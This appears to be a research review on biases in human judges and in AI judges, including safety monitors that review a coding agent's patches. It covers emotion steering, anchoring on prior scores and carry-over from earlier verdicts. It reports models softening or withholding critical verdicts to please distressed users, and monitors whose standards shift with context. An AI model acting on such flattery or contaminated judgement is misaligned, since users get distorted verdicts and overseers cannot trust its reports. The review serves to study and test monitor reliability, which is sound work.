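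Glöckner's account is incomplete. The simulated approval rate started at about 45% instead of the observed 65%, and postponed cases can't easily explain why judges also approved so many requests first thing in the morning. But the original effect is also implausibly large for mental fatigue. A fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to a Cohen's d of 1.96, whereas a replication project across 23 laboratories found an effect of mental depletion of 0.04. Danziger and colleagues could not share the raw data because the people who supplied it did not permit it. Fatigue may have played some part, but we can't determine how much from the approval curve.

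### Temperature and football

Heyes and Saberian reported in 2019 that hot weather made US immigration judges less likely to grant asylum. In about 207,000 cases from 2000 to 2004, the grant rate fell by about 1.1 percentage points for each 10°F rise in outdoor temperature, even though the hearings took place indoors.

Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the data. For example, the court in Arlington, Virginia, had weather readings from Arlington, Texas, and withdrawn or abandoned applications counted as refusals. Correcting the errors cut the estimate to 0.4 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. In a larger sample from 1990 to 2019, grants were slightly more common on warmer days, and the data ruled out an effect as large as the original one. Spamann also found no temperature effect in federal criminal sentencing.

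Heyes and Saberian accepted several corrections but recovered an estimate close to their original by excluding Chinese applicants, many of whom had applied under a special programme. Roodman (2025) reviewed the dispute in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* and sided with Spamann. The exclusion would make sense if judges had little discretion in these cases, but their grant rates varied as widely for Chinese applicants as for others. Roodman also repeated a secondary analysis of California parole decisions. A 10°F rise was associated with a fall of 3.6 points in 2012–15 but only 0.4 points in 2016–19, which was indistinguishable from zero.

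Roodman concluded that publication bias, or some other selective filtering of results, was the only viable explanation for the original findings. Elsewhere, one study found essentially no effect of heat on criminal cases in New South Wales, while others linked heat to harsher outcomes in Texas and India.

Differences in severity between immigration judges are much larger than any of these estimates. Spamann notes that the gap between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles is more than 20 percentage points, even after adjustment for applicants' nationality and other factors. Even if the original temperature estimate had been right, an asylum applicant's chances would have depended far more on the judge than on the weather.

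A third well-known claim is that football losses affect judges' sentencing. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders in Louisiana, where Louisiana State University's team has a devoted following. In the week after the team lost a game that bookmakers had expected it to win, judges gave sentences that were longer by about 32 days, or 6% of the average sentence. Neither unexpected wins nor losses in games expected to be close had a significant effect. Unexpected losses did not affect whether judges chose custody or probation.

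Several checks support a link with the judges' emotions. The effect was larger for judges with bachelor's degrees from the university, while other teams' results and the following week's game had no effect. But the sample includes only 14 upset losses, which affected 781 sentences, so a few unusual weeks could have strongly influenced the result. The estimate of 32 days has a standard error of 13. Eren and Mocan's replication files date from 2019, but no independent re-analysis seems to have appeared.

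*Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2019) comes closest to a second test, using different courts and professional football. In about 22,000 asylum decisions made on Mondays after a game, judges granted 1.4 percentage points fewer requests if their city's team had lost. The whole effect fell on applicants without lawyers. However, Chen and Loecher also report weather effects in asylum and sentencing decisions, where Spamann found none. Their football result independently supports Eren and Mocan's general claim, but it does not test the Louisiana estimate.

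Earlier verdicts can also affect later ones. Eren and Mocan cite research by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, who found that judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to alternate their decisions more than the merits of the cases would explain. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. In the Israeli parole data, by contrast, approvals tended to follow approvals. This may be assimilation, where judges treat a case as more like the previous one than it is, or similar cases may have come up together.

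### Training that helps

Bernardin and Pence found in *Effects of Rater Training* (1980) that warning raters about leniency and halo reduced both but also made ratings less accurate. Raters who have learned to avoid high scores, or similar scores across dimensions, will avoid them even when those scores are correct.

Frame-of-reference training works better. Trainers define each dimension, show examples of good, average and poor performance, and explain the score each deserves. The raters then practise on new examples and get feedback on how their scores differ from the experts'. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found an average improvement in accuracy of d = 0.83. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a later review with more studies, found an average of 0.50, which is still a medium-sized effect by the usual convention.

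The training gives raters a common standard, which mainly addresses differences in how they interpret the scale. The reviews don't show that it protects a rater from stress or a bad mood. The nearest equivalent for an AI judge is a detailed rubric with scored examples. But the choice of examples can introduce bias, as Ahmad and colleagues found when they changed the proportion of acceptances.

### What carries over to AI judges

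The court studies had to compare different cases heard in different conditions, because a human judge can't hear the same request afresh a second time. Researchers can give an AI judge the same case under different conditions as many times as they like, using a fresh call each time.

Old logs are less reliable evidence. If the company's monitor blocks more patches late in a long session, its standard may have drifted, or the coding agent may have left the riskiest changes until last. An engineer could follow Glöckner and simulate what an unbiased monitor would have done with the same workflow, but rescoring the patches in random order would be a more direct test.

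Powell and colleagues' experiment shows why researchers should compare a judge's scores with trusted ones as well as look for a shift in the average. The team also confirmed, with pulse readings and mood questionnaires, that their stress manipulation had worked. In a model whose activations are accessible, a probe might do the same by showing whether an emotional message produced the expected internal change. Without such a check, a null result is as ambiguous as Couture's.

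Couture's distinction between observing and rating also has a rough counterpart in AI judges. An angry message placed before the patch can alter the keys and values the model computes for the patch, while one placed after it can affect only the later steps that lead to the score. Comparing the two positions could help locate the influence, although position might also matter for other reasons.

Explanations based on the human body do not apply to models. A model has no blood sugar, and giving a thousand verdicts does not wear out its weights. Its performance may still change as a conversation grows longer, but pausing would not reverse that. A mood also cannot last from one fresh call to the next, the way a judge's disappointment over a Saturday football game might last until Monday. Within a single conversation, however, an angry message stays in the model's context word for word until software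 removes it, whereas a person's anger usually fades with time.

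## Emotional states in language models and their effect on judgement

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotion also influence its behaviour. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and depends on these representations. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

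### Extracting an emotion vector

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who experiences the emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They started from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

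v(angry) = average for angry stories − average across all emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Some textual features unrelated to emotion still moved the model's activations along these vectors. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions that together explained half the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

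Researchers can use an emotion vector to steer a model or to probe it. Projecting a token's activation onto the "angry" vector shows how strongly the model represents anger at that token.

To check that the readings reflect meaning, the researchers wrote a message from a cheerful user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and wanted more. They changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, which is life-threatening, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The main axis of variation among the vectors also correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence), and another axis correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is (arousal).

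### Steering the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect choices. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from formatting spreadsheets to defrauding elderly people, and asked Claude which it would prefer in every pair, in both orders. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a higher score means more wins. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and the fraud scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

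The researchers then steered the model while it processed half of the activities and repeated the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously won half its comparisons against an unsteered one would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

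Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of each vector's steering effect closely tracked the correlation between its emotion and preference in the unsteered model (r = 0.85). A general disturbance of the activations would be unlikely to produce such a match. However, the steering was strong, at half the typical length of the residual-stream vector in several layers. It was also applied only to the words describing an activity, which is closer to judging an essay with an emotional tone than to judging a neutral essay after reading an angry message.

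### A local signal that can still carry forward

The emotion vectors track whatever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, unlike a person's mood, which usually lasts through a conversation. While Claude reads a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's emotion. At the colon just before Claude's reply, they reflect the emotion of the upcoming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues compared readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the colon, using messages that called for a different emotion in the reply, such as a complaint about a useless answer. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). Readings at the colon were the better predictor of the reply's emotion (r = 0.87 against 0.59).

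The researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the assistant's activations. But a model can use attention to retrieve emotional information from earlier tokens, so an emotion can still have an effect later in the text.

In one example, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in exactly the same words. While Claude processed the shared description, early layers showed little difference between the two versions, but late layers continued to represent more happiness in the "good" one. The gap was large again just before the reply. A monitor that reads a patch after an angry message could similarly continue to represent the anger while it reads the patch. However, the state of the marriage is relevant to Claude's advice about the party, whereas an angry message about a late invoice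 is irrelevant to a monitor's judgement of a patch. The example therefore doesn't show whether a monitor would ignore the anger, as it should.

Direct steering can also have lasting effects. Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and colleagues in which a short period of emotion steering left traces in a model's activations hundreds of tokens later. Berg and Kaiser themselves found that valence hidden in the KV cache shifted choices when the visible text was identical.

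A monitor usually reads about someone else's emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. A monitor reading a furious agent's transcript might therefore represent the agent's anger without that anger affecting its verdict. The separation may be incomplete in practice, so a developer would still have to compare the monitor's scores on transcripts from angry and calm agents.

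### Doubts about what the vectors represent

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that the vectors may largely reflect vocabulary. It repeated the story method using static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could also identify a story's emotion, even on new topics and when the story didn't name the emotion. A story about a desperate man might never use the word "desperate" but still mention arrest, unemployment or divorce, words that often appear near "desperate" in other texts. Directions built from the stories did better than vectors for the emotion words alone, but only by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC.

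This objection weakens the claim that the vectors represent emotion concepts, but it doesn't affect the steering results. The Tylenol result is also hard to explain by vocabulary, because the two messages differ by only one digit. The distinction matters for a monitor that reads code, because programs use words such as "kill", "fatal" and "panic" as ordinary technical terms, and a probe that relied on vocabulary might give a high reading for fear on a harmless patch.

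In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need their emotion directions to classify text as positive or negative. They extracted eight directions from two small Qwen models and removed them from the activations, a method called ablation. As a control, they removed random sets of directions, matching the size of the change. On 600 tweets, removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the random removal in the smaller model and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On 600 sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

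A classifier trained only on the models' emotion readings could label tweets as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. Removing this information did little damage, perhaps because other directions carried the same sentiment. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a mechanism unique to emotion. Both models were tiny by current standards, at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for Claude.

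Steering a model towards a negative emotion can also damage its ability to write coherently. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model steered towards joy stayed fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. If a steered judge gives worse scores, a researcher has to rule out this kind of damage before attributing them to the emotion.

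The strength of steering is also hard to compare between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that all nine models it tested, with up to 3 billion parameters, responded in the expected direction. But similar steering strengths changed the emotion readings more than a hundred times as much in some models as in others. Much of this difference came from the general geometry of each model's activations rather than from how strongly the model represented emotion.

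### Moral ratings

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) came closest to testing a judge with a rating scale. It used 4,678 morally contested situations, originally from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became something the narrator did while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated every version separately, from 1 for a clear moral violation to 7 for fully acceptable or praiseworthy.

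Saim and Jiang used a further 1,008 situations to test whether emotion could reverse a clear moral distinction. These came in groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but not after cheating on him. They gave all four claims the same emotion and counted how often the unreasonable pair scored higher on average than the reasonable pair.

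| Model | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Orderings reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

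Small models shifted most, and the strongest models barely shifted on average, though individual ratings still moved. Under negative emotion, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings shifted by only half a point on average, but the standard deviation of the shifts was 2.29 points. For GPT-5.1, the standard deviation was 0.79 points. Some of this spread may be ordinary variation between runs.

The rewriting may explain part of the shifts. The originals were often sentence fragments, while both new versions were full sentences in the first person. If that change alone made a situation sound more acceptable, it would help explain why two models gave higher ratings even with negative emotions. Comparing the positive and negative versions avoids this problem, and the gap in ratings between them was more than two points in Qwen-3-8B.

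The emotion may also have been relevant to the judgement. Some rewritten versions began with "Out of" followed by the emotion, which turns it into a motive, and people commonly treat motives as morally relevant. Remorse raised ratings despite being negative, perhaps because it shows that the narrator recognises a wrong. Relief lowered them, perhaps because it suggests the narrator expected trouble. Both results seem more likely to come from inferences about the narrator than from the effect of a mood.

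Four human annotators rated 100 of the situations in all three versions. On average, positive emotions raised their ratings by 0.20 points and negative ones by 0.25, and only one annotator showed the pattern typical of the models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' systematic shift. Four people are too few to establish that. Each annotator also saw every version of a situation and may have tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version without seeing the others.

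### Verdicts given to an emotional user

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), Li, Menon and colleagues compared what a model concludes about a person with what it tells that person. They showed seven models 200 posts from one Reddit forum. The models commented on an unnamed narrator in one condition and received the post as a message from the user in the other. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the writer had behaved badly, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

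Without any information about the user's emotions, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of their critical verdicts when they addressed the user. Adding a note to the model's instructions that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld verdicts by an average of 12.9 percentage points. A note about distress raised it by 10.3 points and one about joy by 7.8, so much of the effect did not depend on the emotion being negative.

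The effect varied widely between models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 points, depending on the emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little when the information came from its instructions, but withheld 16 points more when users themselves said they were distressed. In a second set of 400 posts stating unpopular opinions, negative emotions mostly made models avoid taking a position and rarely turned disagreement into agreement.

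*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of emotion from that of conversation length. Simulated users wanted approval for a rash decision, such as leaving a job to write full-time with 500 followers and about $75 a month in writing income. Some users gave all the facts in one message. Others spread the same facts over several messages, either neutrally or with expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation. The study tested six commercial models on three decisions in each of these three formats, with six repetitions, for a total of 324 conversations.

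An AI judge scored how far each response encouraged the decision, from 0 to 100. The average was 12.2 for a single message, 18.6 for the neutral conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. The increase from neutral to distressed was 12.9 points (d = 0.51). The difference between the single message and the neutral conversation wasn't statistically significant. More expensive models weren't consistently more robust. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flagship model, had the largest increase, at 22.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change.

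The judge in this study could itself have been influenced by emotional language. It saw only the model's responses, but responses to distressed users may sound warmer. Scores from a second judge, made by another company, showed nearly the same increase, 13.9 points, though both judges could share this weakness. Two people who scored 72 responses without knowing the condition ranked them much as the AI judge did. Their scores were about 24 points higher, but that difference would cancel out between conditions if it were constant. The rubric also counted a supportive tone as one of eight signs of endorsement, so some of the increase may reflect kinder wording rather than different advice.

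These two studies show that emotion can change what a model tells a user, but not that it changes the model's assessment of the case. Li and colleagues added emotional information only when the model was replying to the user, never when it was judging a third party.

### Emotion in the model that decides

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tried to induce an emotion in the decision-maker itself. They asked models to imagine a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation as the model's own statement while the model played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from a choice of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay $50 but make a profit.

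The researchers tested four models, each in three agent designs, and found no significant effect of emotion on average. With the simplest design, however, anger led Qwen2.5-7B to settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier (d = 1.29) and GPT-oss-20b to settle later (d = 0.85). Anger did not significantly change the quality of choices in rounds 21 to 40 in any of the twelve combinations of model and design, but with 18 games in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a medium-sized effect.

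*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared emotional prompts with steering, mostly in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. Without emotion, the model usually picked the option with the higher average value, so it would usually take a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Steering it towards fear also made it more cautious, but it still took better odds into account.

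The model's written reasoning suggests why the prompts had such extreme effects. The model reasoned calmly about how a frightened person ought to choose, then chose that way. It had been told to play a role, so the emotional prompt was relevant to its task. Steering is a better test of contamination because it gives the model no role to play. Under steering, the model's reasoning took on an emotional tone.

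Some of Tak and colleagues' tasks involved judging other people. Inducing disgust, with either method, made the model condemn the behaviour in moral stories more strongly. Anger led to harsher punishments in legal cases, as it does in some human studies. But neither anger nor sadness reliably made the model rely more on stereotypes when it weighed evidence about a person. Tak and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may have prevented this, though in other tasks reasoning increased the effect of an induced emotion.

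"Negative emotion" is therefore too broad a category to predict which way a verdict will move. Anger induced in the judge led to harsher punishment, while distress in the person receiving the verdict made the verdict gentler. The moral ratings depended largely on what the narrator's emotion implied about the act. Different negative emotions can also have opposite effects on people. Tak and colleagues cite research in which angry participants gave less to welfare recipients than neutral participants did, while sad participants gave more.

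Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered a component whose job is closer to a monitor's. They built an agent from Qwen3-8B with separate modules for planning, deciding and carrying out actions. The "decider" checked whether plans were feasible, diagnosed failures and chose the final answer. They steered it using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and adjusted the features linked to valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control).

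The steered decider sent plans back for revision 23% less often with strongly positive valence than in the neutral state, and 46% less often with moderately high arousal. A monitor whose standards loosened in this way would let more through, but the decider may also have requested fewer revisions because the initial plans were better. Sun and colleagues scored its final choices by whether they matched the agent's most confident answer, which might not be correct. Performance varied much less when they steered random features instead, but they ran this control on a logic test, not on the decider.

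### Small effects on accuracy

Emotional language has little effect on most questions with a definite answer. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing a short emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and general reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed in most combinations of model, emotion and benchmark. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B scored 93.9% without an emotional sentence and between 93.7% and 94.2% with one. The largest fall among the four models tested on these problems was 1.8 points, for GPT-OSS with an angry sentence.

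Stronger wording made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as sentences written by GPT-4o. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt. On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by up to 7.8 points, far more than adding emotion did. An experimenter who rewrites a whole case in an emotional tone could mistake the effect of rewording for the effect of emotion.

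Accuracy can hide changes that matter in judging. Zhao and colleagues point out that an average change near zero may combine gains on some questions with losses on others. Multiple-choice questions also don't involve rating severity, whereas a judge's risk score can fall by a point even if its understanding of the code is unchanged. But a judge's score may also stay stable. Xu and colleagues could often detect a negative cue in a judge's activations when its score hadn't changed.

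### What a test on a monitor would need

None of these experiments had a monitor judge the same case, with a trusted answer, while varying only an irrelevant emotional message. In the moral ratings, the emotion belonged to the person being judged. In the studies of advice, the model had to reply to the person who expressed the emotion. Most monitors report to software or an engineer and have no user to comfort. Anthropic's self-assessment method may be an exception, because Claude assesses a conversation it has just had with the user.

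The material also differs in length. Zhao and colleagues placed sentences of five to eight words directly before a short question. A monitor may read thousands of tokens of code between an angry message and its verdict, which could weaken the effect, though a long transcript may also contain many angry messages, which could strengthen it.

The company with the coding agent could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It would take patches that engineers had already labelled safe or dangerous and have the monitor judge each one twice with the same rubric, once after an angry message about an invoice and once after a calm message of the same length about the same invoice. Separate results for safe and dangerous patches would show whether the angry message made the monitor harsher on everything or worse at telling the two apart.

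The number of patches depends on how much the difference between a patch's two scores varies. For an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

patches, where σ is the standard deviation of those differences. If σ is 1 point, a shift of 0.3 points requires about 87 patches. If σ is 2.29, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B's moral ratings under negative emotion, the same shift requires about 460. Averaging several runs of each patch would reduce the part of σ that comes from random noise, but not the part that arises because anger affects some patches more than others.

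## Carry-over from earlier verdicts, prior scores and other judges

Angry messages are probably rare in a monitor's prompt, but earlier evaluations are common. A company may have a monitor review fifty patches in one conversation, attach the old score when its coding agent resubmits a patch, look up past decisions on similar patches, or show the monitor other models' verdicts. These practices save money or add useful background, but they also let an earlier judgement shift a later one.

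### The judge's own earlier verdicts

In *AMEL*, Sid-Ali (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about 63 items: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. The models judged each item in a fresh context and again after a scripted history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts on other items. The verdicts in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. With ten repetitions of each condition, the experiment produced 84,088 responses.

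In 15.3% of comparisons, a model's most common answer after one of the histories differed from its most common answer in a fresh context. This rate was about 29% for code review and 6% for meals.

The direction of the change is harder to establish because the paper's figures contradict its headline claim that verdicts move towards whichever answer prevailed in the history, with an average shift of about five percentage points (d = −0.17). Sid-Ali measures each shift as the change in the share of a target answer, which is "no" after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories. By that definition, all three kinds of history moved verdicts towards "yes". Mostly-"no" histories cut the share of "no" answers by 11.3 points, balanced histories cut it by 10.1, and mostly-"yes" histories raised the share of "yes" answers by 5.3.

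Two other results in the paper agree with this reading. In GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of "yes" on code samples rose after both kinds of skewed history. Nano also rejected five borderline forum comments ten times out of ten in a fresh context, but accepted them all ten times after a history of mostly rejections.

The headline average combines −11.3, −10.1 and +5.3, although all three figures represent increases in "yes" answers. On a single scale, "yes" answers rose by about nine points on average. About 7% of responses contained no clear yes or no, and the headline effect size, d, ranged from −0.32 to −0.03 depending on how Sid-Ali filled these gaps.

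The histories may have made judges more lenient by showing them what standard to apply. Nano was initially very strict when reviewing code, giving "yes" an average probability of only 0.13, although Sid-Ali had written a third of the samples to be clearly good. The verdicts in the histories were accurate, so they could serve as worked examples. When Sid-Ali replaced 50 balanced verdicts with 50 trivia questions and answers, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama.

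The proportion of rejections among worked examples is usually irrelevant, so the better measure of contamination is the difference in verdicts between mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. Judges answered "yes" about six points more often after the mostly-"no" histories. Human raters show the same contrast effect. The rejected items in the histories were blatantly bad, such as code containing passwords, so a borderline sample may look good beside them.

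*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when the earlier verdicts were the judges' own. Three models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, and the other two models behaved similarly.

Part of this gap could arise without any bias. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 of 30 proposals. After an acceptance, 19 of the remaining 29 are acceptable (65.5%), while after a rejection, 20 are (69.0%). This judge would show a gap of 3.4 points despite being consistent. The 95% interval for the observed gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, so some contrast probably remains, but it may be only about half the observed gap.

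Sid-Ali also found that mostly-"no" histories had larger effects than mostly-"yes" ones, shifting the average item by 16.9 points compared with 11.1, ignoring direction. Overall, five verdicts shifted answers about as much as fifty. However, the experiment did not test histories shorter than five, and in a separate test of Llama's token probabilities, the effect grew between 5 and 50 verdicts.

Another experiment placed five "no"-skewed turns at the start, at the end or spread throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn history. The shift was between 36 and 39 points in every case, and Sid-Ali concludes that position doesn't matter. But fully balanced 50-turn histories shifted the same two models by about as much on the same code samples. The five skewed turns may have added nothing to the shift, in which case their position could not have mattered.

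### What a five-point shift does to 10,000 verdicts

Suppose the company's monitor judges 10,000 patches in long conversations, and the history makes it, on average, five percentage points more likely to allow a patch. It would then allow about 500 more patches than in fresh contexts. The number of changed verdicts could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. At Sid-Ali's rate of 15.3%, the usual verdict would change on about 1,530 patches.

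Cases near the threshold should be the easiest to change. If the monitor allows a patch with probability p, the log-odds are z = log(p / (1 − p)), and a small change in z alters the probability by approximately

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in z

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the monitor is nearly certain. Raising z by 0.5 increases a patch's chance of approval from 50% to 62%, but a patch that starts at 98% rises to only 98.8%.

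Sid-Ali's results partly fit this account. The effect was more than twice as large on items where a model's fresh answers varied most (d = −0.36) as on items where it gave the same answer every time (d = −0.15). The average shifts were 13.5 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively, but these are only a rough guide to size because they mix target answers in the same way as the headline figure.

If these figures applied to the 10,000 patches and every shift were towards approval, most of the extra approvals would come from cases that seemed settled. About 610 patches would fall into the most uncertain group and account for 82 extra approvals. Another 630 or so, with an average shift of 9.2 points, would account for 58. The remaining 8,760, on which the monitor always gave the same answer in a fresh context, would account for about 360. Although a patch in the most uncertain group is over three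 times as likely to get a changed verdict as one of these, the seemingly settled patches contribute more changes because there are so many of them.

A small nudge to nearly certain answers wouldn't produce an average shift as large as 4.1 points. The five forum comments that went from unanimous rejection to unanimous acceptance are extreme examples of this shift. A judge that gives the same answer ten times in a fresh context can therefore still change its verdict when the context changes.

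### A prior score left in the prompt

When the monitor blocks a patch, the coding agent may revise it and submit it again. The company's software might then attach a note such as "attempt 2, prior score 7". Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of such notes on 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The researchers gave the judges either no history, a statement that the text was a revision, or that statement plus an attempt number and a prior score. They drew the prior scores at random from below the threshold, so the scores contained no information about the text.

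| Judge | Change in score with full note | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, two of them only slightly lower. The effect on decisions depended on how many texts already scored close to 4. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B had similar shifts in score, but Qwen's acceptance rate fell twice as far. The average shift was −0.05 for code review and about −0.3 for the other three kinds of task.

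In people, anchoring means that an estimate moves towards a number seen beforehand, even an arbitrary one. If the judges were anchoring, a prior score of 1 should lower a verdict more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a creative-writing text. Without the note, the model gave the digit "5" a probability of 93%. With the note, almost all the probability moved to "4", and the value of the prior score made hardly any difference. The model may have been responding to the earlier rejection of the text. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the verdict by about 0.27 points.

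The judges had no way to detect that the scores were random. If another evaluator had actually rejected the same text, that would be evidence of poor quality, and a judge could reasonably lower its score. But the company usually wants a new assessment of the revised patch, and the old score applies to an earlier version. If the old score also influences the monitor, an engineer who sees two bad scores may wrongly treat them as independent assessments.

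A second experiment used 441 messages from a commercial compliance system. People had given each message one of three labels, and the system's original classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied a wrong label themselves, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

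### Retrieved past cases

A company may show a judge similar past cases to keep the judge's decisions consistent. A past case contains facts and a recorded outcome, and the two can have opposite effects on a new decision. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated these effects using claims for refunds, warranty repairs and the like.

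In one request, a customer wants a refund for a cooperative game after an update removed its online mode. The customer has owned the game for nine days and played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw three near-copies of the request that the company had supposedly denied, it never approved the refund in six attempts. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the refund all six times.

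The main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies, chosen because DeepSeek approved them in some attempts and denied them in others. The researchers showed DeepSeek three near-copies whose facts clearly supported either approval or denial. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates.

| Recorded decision on past cases | Facts supported approval | Facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
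| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by an average of 41.7 points. This shift of the new verdict towards the old ones is called assimilation. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, called contrast. When no decisions were shown, approval was 26.2 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after past cases that deserved denial. For example, three hours of play may look excessive when three other customers each played for less than two. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 and −21.0 points.

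The contrast might have been a useful correction if the comparison revealed real weaknesses in a request. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone. The effect of the facts was −24.6 points on requests they would approve and −23.3 on those they would deny, so the comparison also moved the model away from their verdict on requests they would approve. The contrast could still come from a sensible way of reading precedents, in which the model detects what a request lacks but gives it more weight than the policy does.

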